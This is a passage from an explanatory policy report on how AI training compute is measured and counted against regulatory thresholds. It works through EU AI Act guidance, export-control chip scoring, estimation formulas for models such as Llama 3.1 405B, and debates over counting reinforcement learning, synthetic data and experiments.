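In 2023 the government used a different measure for AI chips, called total processing performance. It is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. The rule gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Both come to 4,800, the score at which the chip falls under the controls. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one applies. Integer and floating-point operations count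 equally. The regulations still require exporters of AI hardware to give the score in their licence applications, according to a copy on CustomsMobile that was checked for updates on 26 August 2026.

The H100 scores 15,824 at 16 bits (989 × 16) and 15,832 at 8 bits (1,979 × 8). The small difference comes from rounding, and both scores are more than three times the limit. The older A100 performs 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so it scores 4,992, which is 4% over the limit.

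The two H100 scores match because a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers can often be rearranged to multiply twice as many 8-bit ones. A manufacturer can therefore double its advertised speed by quoting it at 8 bits instead of 16, or multiply it by eight by quoting it at 2 bits, with the same hardware. Cadence, which makes software for chip designers, objects in a blog post that one 16-bit multiply-add is not at all equivalent to eight 2-bit ones. Multiplying the speed by bit length removes the advantage of quoting it at fewer bits, so the chip gets about the same score whichever speed its maker advertises.

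### Should AI laws weight operations by precision?

An AI law could copy this method by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. The EU threshold of 10^25 operations, if taken as 16-bit operations, would become 1.6 × 10^26 bit-operations.

The best reason to count bit-operations is that outsiders could check the figure more easily. The 5,000 chips in the earlier example would produce about 1.1 × 10^26 bit-operations in 40 days at either precision. An inspector who knew the number of chips, the hours they ran and the share of maximum speed they reached wouldn't need to ask about number formats.

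But weighting would weaken the link between the threshold and what a model can do. The model with 200 billion parameters would be above the threshold if its developer trained it at 16 bits (1.9 × 10^26 bit-operations), but well below it at 8 bits (9.6 × 10^25) or 4 bits (4.8 × 10^25). If the rounding did little harm, the three versions would be about equally capable, but the 16-bit version would have different legal duties. Developers already save money by using lower precision, and weighting would give them another reason to use it.

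Counting operations equally at every precision is also imperfect. If a model trained at 4 bits turns out noticeably worse than the same model trained at 16 bits, an equal count overstates how much the 4-bit operations contributed. But counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation would discount it too much. If each 8-bit operation contributed only half as much to the model, the developer would gain nothing from doubling the speed and would have little reason to train at 8 bits except to save memory.

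Export officials want to know how much work a chip can do, and weighting operations by the number of bits suits that purpose. Lawmakers who use training compute as a rough sign of a model's abilities would do better to count all operations equally, as the Commission does, and ask developers to state the precision so that others can check the total.

### Skipped zeros and minor work

Developers can set some of the numbers in a neural network to zero with little loss of accuracy, and some chips can skip multiplications by zero. Manufacturers may therefore quote two speeds for the same chip. The dense speed applies when the chip works through a whole matrix, while the sparse speed also counts the multiplications it skips. Qualcomm (2025), a chip maker, warns that buyers need to know which speed they are reading.

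The H100's sparse speed at 16 bits is about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the same as its dense speed at 8 bits, so the two are easy to confuse. A developer that used the sparse speed to estimate the 40-day, 16-bit run would report 1.4 × 10^25 operations, about twice the 6.8 × 10^24 that took place. The export rule prevents this by requiring dense values. The Commission asks for "peak theoretical performance" without specifying dense or sparse, but its worked example for the H100 uses the dense value, 989 trillion.

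A developer might also skip multiplications by zero during training. On a natural reading of the AI Act, a multiplication that no chip performs is not an operation, so the developer can leave it out of the count. The Commission's formula of six operations per parameter per token would include it, but the Commission offers that formula only for some dense models.

Finally, training includes arithmetic other than matrix multiplication. After multiplying, the program may add a constant to each result or normalise a list of numbers, which means rescaling them to a standard range. If normalisation takes five operations per number, a list of 8,192 numbers requires about 41,000 operations. Multiplying the same list by an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix takes 134 million, over 3,000 times as many. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers ignore such work as long as all their approximations together change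 the total by less than 5%.

### Which choices can decide a case

The table shows how much each choice can change a model's total relative to the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. The last column gives the model's total on the usual count, in which a multiply-add is two operations, assignments don't count, and all number formats count equally.

| Choice | Effect on the total | Models whose position changes |
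|---|---|---|
| Counting a multiply-add as one operation | halves it | from 1 to 2 × 10^25, now below |
| Adding one assignment per multiply-add | raises it by half | from 6.7 × 10^24 to 10^25, now above |
| Leaving out integers, if they are a third of the work | lowers it by a third | from 1 to 1.5 × 10^25, now below |
| Weighting by bits, for training at 8 bits | halves it | from 1 to 2 × 10^25, now below |
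| Weighting by bits, for training at 4 bits | divides it by four | from 1 to 4 × 10^25, now below |
| Using a chip's sparse speed for dense work | doubles it | from 5 × 10^24 to 10^25, now above |
| Ignoring minor work | lowers it by up to 5% | from 1 to 1.05 × 10^25, now below |

Minor work is too small to matter because it is well within the Commission's 30% margin for estimates. The other counting choices change the total by more than that margin, and their effects can combine. A developer that counted each multiply-add once and left out integer operations that made up a third of the work would report only a third of the usual total. It would report a model with 2.9 × 10^25 operations as having 9.7 × 10^24.

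The European Commission's guidelines reject most of these counts, either expressly or through the formulas, but they don't settle how to count integer operations. The American states' statutes settle that question but leave multiply-adds and precision to engineering custom. That custom is clear enough for a developer that wants to follow it, but a regulator would have a stronger case against one that doesn't if the law stated that a multiply-add is two operations and that precision doesn't affect the count.

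## How is the compute of a training run calculated?

Developers estimate the total compute of a training run rather than counting each operation. They work from a few quantities they already know, either about the model and its training data or about the chips. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives a formula for each method.

Both estimates can be made for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2024, because Meta published the inputs. Few developers do this. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes reporting training compute as unusual.

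### From the model's design

The Commission's general rule is to multiply the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each, where a full pass is one forward pass and one backward pass. For a typical language model this simplifies to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The forward pass uses two of the six operations and the backward pass uses four, because the backward pass needs two calculations that are each the same size as the forward pass. One finds how much the inputs to each layer, or stage, of the model contributed to the error, so that the program can continue to the previous layer. The other finds how much each parameter contributed, so that the program can adjust it.

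Adjusting each parameter takes another 10 or 20 operations, but the program does this once per batch of tokens instead of once per token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, a batch contained 16 million tokens for most of the training. The formula counts 96 million operations per parameter for a batch of that size, so the operations for the adjustment are negligible.

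*Llama 3.1*, a technical note on the model, gives the number of training tokens as 15.6 trillion. The model has 405 billion parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token. Multiplying by 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta's paper gives for the training budget. This is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's.

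D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training, including repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion and the total compute about 1.5 × 10^23, which is above the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. A developer that counted each token only once would get less than 10^21.

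### Attention over long inputs

The formula leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the tokens before it. The formula counts only operations that use the model's parameters, and these comparisons multiply data by other data. They take more compute as inputs get longer, because each token is compared with more earlier tokens.

The amount of compute that attention adds to a training run depends on the length of the inputs. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, which is how many numbers it uses to represent a token inside each layer. In the forward pass, attention takes about 2 × 126 × 16,384 operations per token, multiplied by the length of the input in tokens. For inputs of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, that comes to 3.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Calculations with the model's parameters take 8.1 × 10^11,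 so attention adds 4%. For the longest inputs, of 131,072 tokens, it adds 67%. The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass for both kinds of work, so the percentages are the same for the two passes combined.

Meta used long inputs only towards the end of training, for about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total. If all of those inputs had been the maximum length, the training compute would be 4.07 × 10^25, 7% more than the formula gives. The detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25.

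Engineers can also count attention differently. NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for training this model on one input of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% above the formula instead of 4%. The higher figure is about what one gets by comparing every token with every other, including later ones, although a language model may only use earlier ones. Some software computes the comparisons with later tokens and discards the results, while other software skips them.

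To keep the omission small, the Commission offers the formula only for "large" models, which a footnote defines as those with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This definition seems to be a mistake. Even for inputs of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is only about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The test makes sense if it refers to the model's width, as it does in Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the guidelines cite for the formula. The width of Llama 3.1 405B is 24 times one twelfth of the input length at its usual length, but only 1.5 times at its longest. A developer that trained mainly on very long inputs would easily pass the footnote's test and could still underestimate its compute by a large fraction.

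### Active and total parameters

The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters. That is correct for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, in which much of the model is split into separate blocks called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Erben and colleagues count only these, because the rest add no computation for that token.

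*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that compares the compute of several open models, does the same. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations with active parameters, about an eighth of the EU threshold, and 4.1 × 10^25 with total parameters, about four times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines allow the lower figure, which is the correct one, because they offer the short formula only for "some dense" models, and under the general rule an unused expert adds no operations. But someone who missed that restriction and used total parameters would overstate Trinity Large's compute by a factor of 31.

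DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model of 2026, is much closer to the 10^25 threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developer's technical report, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and pre-training on "more than 32T" tokens. At exactly 32 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or 9.4 × 10^24. The total reaches 10^25 at about 34 trillion tokens, so the reported figure leaves open whether the model crossed the threshold.

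The formula also leaves out the computing used for this model's attention and post-training. Adding 7%, as for Llama 3.1 405B, would bring the total above 10^25, although DeepSeek designed the model to need less attention work on long inputs. It is therefore unclear from the published numbers whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds 10^25, but it is far below 10^26 unless post-training took many times as much computing as pre-training. Mistakenly using total parameters in the formula would give 3.1 × 10^26.

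### From the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model. The Commission's formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the job achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the chips are of different types, it uses a weighted average of their speeds.

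Meta's model card, which Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for training the model, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a utilisation of 38% to 43% of that peak, depending on the stage of training, so the estimate is between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

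Utilisation is usually the hardest of the four inputs to get right. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, so a developer that guesses could be wrong by a factor of three.

The word "utilisation" also has more than one meaning. Monitoring software often reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which a chip was doing anything, however slowly. This figure can be close to 100% in a run that achieves 40% of peak speed. If Meta had put 95% into the formula, the result for Llama 3.1 405B would have been 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and the model would have appeared to be a frontier model under California's law.

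Recomputed steps cause a subtler error. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the program discard them and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, raising the total from six to eight. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of the count, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving it out, because the repeated work saves memory without making the model more capable.

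The formula based on the model's design never includes recomputation, but the hardware formula does unless the utilisation figure excludes it. Engineers use "model FLOPs utilisation" for a figure that counts only the operations the model needs, such as Meta's 38% to 43%. A developer that counted all the arithmetic on its chips, including recomputation, could overstate its compute by a third. In its annex, the Commission asks for "GPU utilisation" without specifying whether the figure should include recomputation.

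One of the annex's examples suggests that assuming a utilisation can distort the estimate. Model H has a billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours, from which the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations by assuming 50% utilisation. For the formula based on parameters and tokens to give that total, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* calculates 5.4 × 10^22 operations from 9 trillion tokens. If that is Model H, the two estimates differ by a factor of 12, and only the Commission's is above its threshold of 10^23. The gap would mean either that the chips ran at about 4% of their peak speed or that many of the hours were spent on something other than training this model.

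### Why the two estimates for Llama differ

For Llama 3.1 405B, the methods agree much better.

| Method | Assumptions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Design | six operations per parameter per token | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Design | the same, plus attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Chips | 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Chips | 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Chips | 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Chips | 41% utilisation, with a tenth of the hours lost | 4.05 × 10^25 |

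Meta reports 41% utilization for 16,384 chips on inputs of ordinary length, so 4.5 × 10^25 operations is the most reasonable of the three simple chip estimates. It is 19% higher than the result of the short formula.

Attention accounts for part of the gap. The chips performed the attention operations, and Meta's utilisation figure presumably includes them, so the fairer comparison is with 4.06 × 10^25, which leaves a gap of 11%.

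Idle time could account for the rest. The total chip time in Meta's model card may include hours when the chips were idle, whereas the utilisation figures probably cover only the time when training was running. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and an effective training time "higher than 90%". If it was exactly 90%, the chip estimate falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost the same as the design estimate with attention.

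This match may be partly luck. "Higher than 90%" could mean 97%, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation in this run by only about 1%. The model card also doesn't specify whether the 30.84 million hours include fine-tuning. If they do, some of the gap is fine-tuning compute that the token count leaves out. Every estimate in the table is between 10^25 and 10^26, so none of this affects the model's legal position.

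### Which method is better?

The Frontier Model Forum accepts both methods but calls the design formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about the model. Developers may regard a model's architecture and the size of its data set as trade secrets.

They give different advice mainly because they weigh secrecy differently. A developer that has all the inputs can calculate from the design how many operations each stage used, which chip records don't show. If a cluster trains a model and also runs work that the law excludes, the hardware total includes both, and Erben and colleagues note that existing tools can't separately measure the utilisation of two programs on one chip. The records also leave out work done on other companies' chips, such as when a developer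 pays to generate training data with another company's model.

A developer should do both calculations. Idle time and attention may explain a difference of 10% or 20%, as for Llama 3.1 405B, but a factor of 12 means that at least one input is wrong. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods gave similar results for models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the details. Even when researchers had to guess some inputs, the results were usually within a factor of two of each other.

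### Reinforcement learning

Both shortcuts work best for pre-training, in which every token goes through one forward and one backward pass. Reinforcement learning is less regular. The model writes answers to problems, software scores them, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing an answer requires only forward passes, which take two operations per active parameter per token, while training on it takes the usual six. The developer may generate many answers to each problem and train the model on only a few.

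Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it on 2 trillion of them. Generating the answers takes 2 × 10^24 operations and training on them takes 1.2 × 10^24, for a total of 3.2 × 10^24. Applying the factor of six only to the training tokens would give 1.2 × 10^24, while applying it to every generated token would give 6 × 10^24. To get the right total, the developer needs separate records of the two token counts.

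Developers often run other models during training, such as one that scores the answers and a frozen copy of the original model for checking how far the new version has drifted from it. Each of these adds forward passes, and whether those passes belong in the total depends on the law's rules about which work counts.

Reinforcement learning complicates the hardware method, because chips run much less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is being trained. The model generates an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Some chips may also sit idle while the longest answer finishes or generated code runs. A million H100-hours come to 1.4 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation, but only 3.6 × 10^23 at 10%. A developer that applied its pre-training utilisation to the whole project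 could therefore overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning several times over.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a good pre-training figure, 32 trillion tokens, but an outsider cannot use it to calculate the compute of post-training. To do that, an outsider would also need the number of tokens generated and the number trained on, for each specialist model and for the final model. According to DeepSeek, post-training used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce the specialists, each in a different field, then combined them into one model through distillation.

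### A margin of 30%

The Commission's 30% margin is a share of the number the provider reports, so if a provider reports 0.9 × 10^25, the true total could be anywhere from 0.63 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^25. If the margin were a share of the true total, the range would be 0.69 × 10^25 to 1.29 × 10^25.

This leaves a wide range in which a provider can't tell from an acceptable estimate whether its model is above or below the threshold. The provider can be confident that the model is below 10^25 only if the estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24, and that it is above only if the estimate is over about 1.43 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training alone, at 9.4 × 10^24, is within this range.

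The Commission allows the 30% margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 can't use the margin to report 0.9 × 10^25, since it doesn't believe the lower number. It must also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines give no rule for a provider whose best estimate is 0.9 × 10^25 but whose range of uncertainty extends past the threshold. The AI Act's presumption applies to the actual total, so that provider bears some risk if it treats the model as below the threshold.

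A 30% margin of error is easy to meet for ordinary pre-training. For Llama 3.1 405B, the range around the simplest estimate extends to 4.9 × 10^25 and includes every other figure in the table. The margin is hard to meet for reinforcement learning because, in the example above, using the wrong token count changes the result by a factor of two or more.

### Estimating from outside

Epoch AI and other outsiders can use the same formulas, but they have to replace missing inputs with reports, leaks or typical values. This can make the result very uncertain, as it does for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Erben and colleagues cite a report that its training used about 25,000 A100 chips, and they say a leading training run usually lasts two to four months. With 60 days and a utilisation of 20%, the hardware formula gives 8 × 10^24. With 120 days and 60%, it gives 4.9 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate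 of 2.1 × 10^25 is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale and above the EU threshold, but the low end of the range is below the threshold.

When outsiders don't know the number of chips or tokens either, they have to estimate compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI's estimates made this way are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model it puts at 10^25 could easily have taken 4.5 × 10^24 or 2.2 × 10^25. The method also overestimates compute when a developer has found a more efficient way to train, because the model then scores better than others trained with the same compute.

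Post-training is the hardest part to estimate from outside the company. When Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of leading reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that had published details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. For the other developers, outsiders had neither the token counts needed for the design formula nor a figure for chip utilisation.

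## Which work counts towards a model's total?

A developer with complete records can calculate how many operations each piece of work took, but it still has to decide which pieces count as training, because training has no natural beginning or end. Developers run small experiments for months before the main run and use other models to write some of the training data. Some runs crash, and developers abandon some versions that turn out badly. After pre-training, they train and test the model further, often continuing after release.

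Suppose a company has these records for one language model, in units of 10^24 operations.

| Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 | 11 |
| Discarded experiments | 3 | 14 |

The EU threshold is 10 in these units. The model is below it if the company counts only pre-training and reinforcement learning, and above it if the company also counts the computing used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission's 30% margin doesn't resolve this, because it allows for uncertainty about how much computing a company did, and this company knows the exact amount.

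### Intention, effect and expenditure

Recital 111 of the AI Act counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Read literally, this covers the discarded experiments, since the company ran them to get a better model. It arguably leaves out training a model to refuse criminal requests, because that training is meant to restrict the model.

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission decides what counts by effect instead of intention. Providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, especially compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. The Commission thinks methods change too quickly for a complete list, so it gives examples of work that providers may leave out and warns that these may change too. A court could prefer the recital's wording, but the Commission says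 it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief gives no general definition of which work counts. It leaves out discarded versions on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them, which suggests a test based on what ends up in the parameters.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, start from what the developer spends. They propose seven principles:

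1. Count all the computing and technical costs that go into the project before the final system exists, even for work that the final parameters don't strictly depend on. This includes preparing data, training a teacher model for distillation, recomputing steps and training versions that the developer later discards. The purpose is to close loopholes.

2. Leave out openly available resources that existed before the project. Their records are often unreliable, and anybody can use them for free. A regulator may still want to count anything that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and leave it out of the total.

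3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't also make the model more capable, so that developers aren't discouraged from doing it.

4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical to obtain, for example when a developer pays to use another company's model.

5. Require an itemised report that a regulator can audit. For each activity, the developer would give its purpose, the calculation, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption.

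6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger the legal duties. Data written by people is expensive but takes no computing, while data written by models is cheap but takes a lot. A developer could therefore stay under a single threshold by changing the mix.

7. Update the thresholds and counting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

Casper and colleagues didn't write these principles for any particular law. They acknowledge that detailed reports would burden developers and could expose sensitive information.

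### Pre-training, fine-tuning and restarts

Everyone counts pre-training. In early 2025 it was less certain whether fine-tuning counts in the EU. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* concluded from the recital that it "likely" does. The Commission's annex now leaves little doubt that it counts, because fine-tuning updates the parameters. Casper and colleagues would count it too, unless its only purpose is to reduce risk. The Forum doesn't discuss fine-tuning separately, but it refers to post-trained variants that may each exceed a threshold, which suggests that a variant's total includes its post-training.

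Crashes make even pre-training harder to count. After a crash, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the parameters and loses the work done since then. Suppose the company lost 0.4 units this way, on top of the 7 that led to the final parameters. The Commission's general rule seems to exclude the lost work, because it contributed nothing to the model, and so does the Forum's rule on discarded versions. Casper and colleagues would include it because the company used that computing. A total calculated from chip-hours also includes it unless the company subtracts it.

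If a whole run fails but the company starts the next one from its saved parameters, the first run contributes to the final model. The Commission says a provider who builds on existing parameters should count the compute used to train them.

Under the guidelines, everything the provider does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, including after release, is work on the same model. If the company had used no synthetic data and released its model at 9.5 units, another 0.8 units of reinforcement learning a year later would bring the total to 10.3. The later training fits the recital's phrase "prior to deployment", even though the original model had already been released, because it takes place before the improved version is deployed.

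Parallel versions are harder to classify. Suppose the company makes a coding model and a writing model from the same pre-training run, using 2.5 units of further training for one and 2.8 for the other. Separately, they total 9.5 and 9.8. Together, they total 12.3, with the shared work counted once. The Commission treats the provider's later development as part of one model, which supports the combined total, but it counts only compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which supports separate totals. The Forum assumes separate totals. If several variants exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one in each six-month period. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead, but leave the details to others.

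### Reinforcement learning

Suppose the company used 1.5 of its 2.5 units of reinforcement learning to generate attempts at tasks and 1 to update the model. If only the updates counted, pre-training and reinforcement learning would total 8 units instead of 9.5.

The rules in the Commission's annex cover both the updates and the attempts in reinforcement learning, though the annex doesn't mention it by name. The updates count because they change the parameters. The attempts are private training data generated by a model, so the Commission's rule on synthetic data applies, and the company should include even the attempts it discarded.

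Many developers use a second model, called a reward model, to score the attempts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model, but doesn't mention the compute used to run it. Running it probably counts under the general rule, because the scores guide the main model's training. Casper and colleagues would count both training and running the reward model as part of the project.

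The Forum's brief mentions neither reinforcement learning nor synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, updating the model's weights counts as training on any reading, but a developer following the brief could argue for leaving out the compute used to generate the model's attempts. This omission mattered less when post-training used very little compute. Post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite.

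### Synthetic data

The recital lists synthetic data generation. The Commission says that if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the operations for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

This rule alone can determine whether a model reaches the threshold. If the invented company kept a tenth of the text it generated, counting only that tenth would add 0.15 units instead of 1.5, and the total of 9.65 would be below the threshold.

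However, the Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. This reason holds for text collected from the internet, but not for data the developer generated itself. As written, the exclusion would let the company reduce its total from 11 to 9.5 by publishing its synthetic data. Competitors could then use the data too, so a company might not do this with its most valuable material. The six-month rule that Casper and colleagues suggest would stop a developer from excluding data by publishing it just before the project.

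Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts only if the data is private, no matter who generated it. A developer that buys private synthetic data therefore has to estimate the seller's compute. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating it from the market price of computing. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, a $200,000 bill would imply about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. The bill also covers the seller's profit and other costs, so this estimate would probably be too high.

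The guidelines also define a narrower total for models without systemic risk, in which training compute includes only the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. Providers compare this total with the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23, which helps identify general-purpose models. To find out whether a model has systemic risk, though, a provider has to use the broader total. If the model is near 10^25, the provider can't skip that calculation by assuming the model has no systemic risk.

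### Experiments and discarded versions

The Commission lets providers leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are failed experiments in generating data and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. The company's 3 units of experiments therefore don't count towards the total.

Casper and colleagues would include experiments, except those too remote from the project. A good argument for this is that developers often learn from experiments how to get more ability out of each operation, which a count of the final run alone misses. A company that uses 3 units of computing to find a better training method may produce a stronger model than one that uses the same amount on a longer run.

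But experiments are difficult to assign to a particular model. If these experiments informed three models, the company could add all 3 units to each model's total, which counts the same work three times, or divide them equally, which is arbitrary. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable because a company's research is never completely separate from its products. Counting experiments would also give a developer near the threshold a reason to do less research or to assign it to another project.

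Choosing among finished versions is a harder case than research. Suppose the company fine-tunes ten versions, at 0.2 units each, and releases the best. The Forum would count 0.2. The Commission's reasoning about samples would give 2, because the company needed all ten versions to find it. But staff also learn a lesson by comparing the versions, and the Commission wouldn't count computing used to learn lessons. The annex doesn't say which rule applies.

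### Tests and safety training

The Commission excludes "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, from the total. If a company trains the model on the failures its red team finds, the testing is no longer purely diagnostic, and the operations used to produce those examples should probably count.

Casper and colleagues include testing in development, so a test of how well the model writes code would count, but they would exclude a test of whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, because the developer runs that test only to reduce risk. The Forum doesn't discuss tests, but it measures only training.

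The disagreement is sharper over safety training. Under the Commission's annex, it counts like any other training because it updates the parameters. If the company's model stood at 9.9 units, spending another 0.2 on teaching it to refuse dangerous requests would take it over the threshold, so the company might do less of this training. Casper and colleagues would prevent this by exempting training that only reduces risk. They would also exempt filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data.

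Training often has more than one effect. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it less likely to do harm, but it also makes it more useful. A developer could therefore describe much of its post-training as safety work to keep it out of the total. Casper and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that regulators can audit. Erben and colleagues advise against any exemption for safety work, because safety methods can add to a model's capabilities and the two are often hard to separate.

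The Commission's approach seems better here. It exempts most safety testing, which is fairly easy to identify, and counts training, so regulators don't have to judge the purpose of each run. Counting training may discourage some developers just below the threshold from doing safety training, but refusal training is usually a small part of the total compute, so few models will be close enough for it to matter. A developer can also train a separate model to block dangerous requests. The Forum wouldn't add that model's compute to the main model's total if the developer never trained the two together.

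### Moving work out of the count

A narrow count is easy to apply. If only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler prefer, a developer could take its total from one large run, and a regulator would have less to check. But a narrow count also gives developers a reason to move work to stages that aren't counted.

Suppose a law counts only the compute used for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and a developer plans to use 8.5 units for the first and 2 for the second, a total of 10.5. The developer then uses 3 units to generate better training data, which lets it reduce pre-training to 7.4. The counted total falls to 9.4, although the developer has used 12.4 units. If the better data makes up for the shorter run, the developer gets an equally capable model that stays under the threshold. Developers also have ordinary engineering reasons to use synthetic data, so a regulator could rarely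 prove that a developer used it to avoid the law.

The Forum's definition of a model leaves a different gap. A developer could train a coding model and a science model separately, at 9 units each, and offer them through one product that sends each question to the better of the two. The Forum would treat them as two models because they were never trained together, so each would be below the threshold even though the user benefits from 18 units of training.

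Casper and colleagues propose a broad count that would include the computing used to generate synthetic data. They are especially concerned about distillation, where a developer can leave the teacher model's training out of the total. They cite the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting that training, but the final version excludes it.

A broad count can also be a worse measure of what the threshold is supposed to indicate. Casper and colleagues would include recomputation, which repeats work to save memory. If the company recomputed every forward pass during pre-training, its 7 units would become about 9.3, but the model would be the same. A developer with less memory could then face heavier duties than a competitor with an identical model.

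Their separate cost threshold deals with developers who replace computing with paid human work. If the invented company hired experts to write its extra data instead of generating it, its total would fall from 14 units to 12.5 on the broad count and from 11 to 9.5 under the Commission's rules, but its costs could rise by millions of dollars.

Erben and colleagues think a cost threshold is feasible but see little advantage in it. Nobody has settled whether the cost of a model includes salaries and experiments, and regulators would have to adjust the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

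### A framework for the EU threshold

*Beyond Training* describes the study by Erben and colleagues as the most technically detailed defence of compute thresholds. It proposes how to define, measure and update the EU threshold. Under its definition, work counts if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the current state of that model?

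Under the second question, the attempts generated during reinforcement learning also count. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, which learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the operations. The moves count because they depended on how well the system played at the time, and would have been much less useful for training a different system.

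By the same reasoning, Erben and colleagues leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They compare generating it to preparing an ordinary data set, and point out that the compute can be impossible to trace. The public data set UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from 17 models, and the compute used for many of them is undisclosed. They also don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

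Reusability is a weak reason for leaving the data out, because developers can also reuse pre-trained parameters, and those count. The difficulty of tracing the compute is a better reason, but it applies mainly to data from outside the company, since a company can keep records of the data it generates itself. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendation conflicts with recital 111. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the expert group behind the study also informed the Commission's guidelines. On this point, however, the Commission followed the recital.

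The framework also leaves out discarded versions and failed experiments. The four approaches give these results for the invented company, assuming it keeps its synthetic data private.

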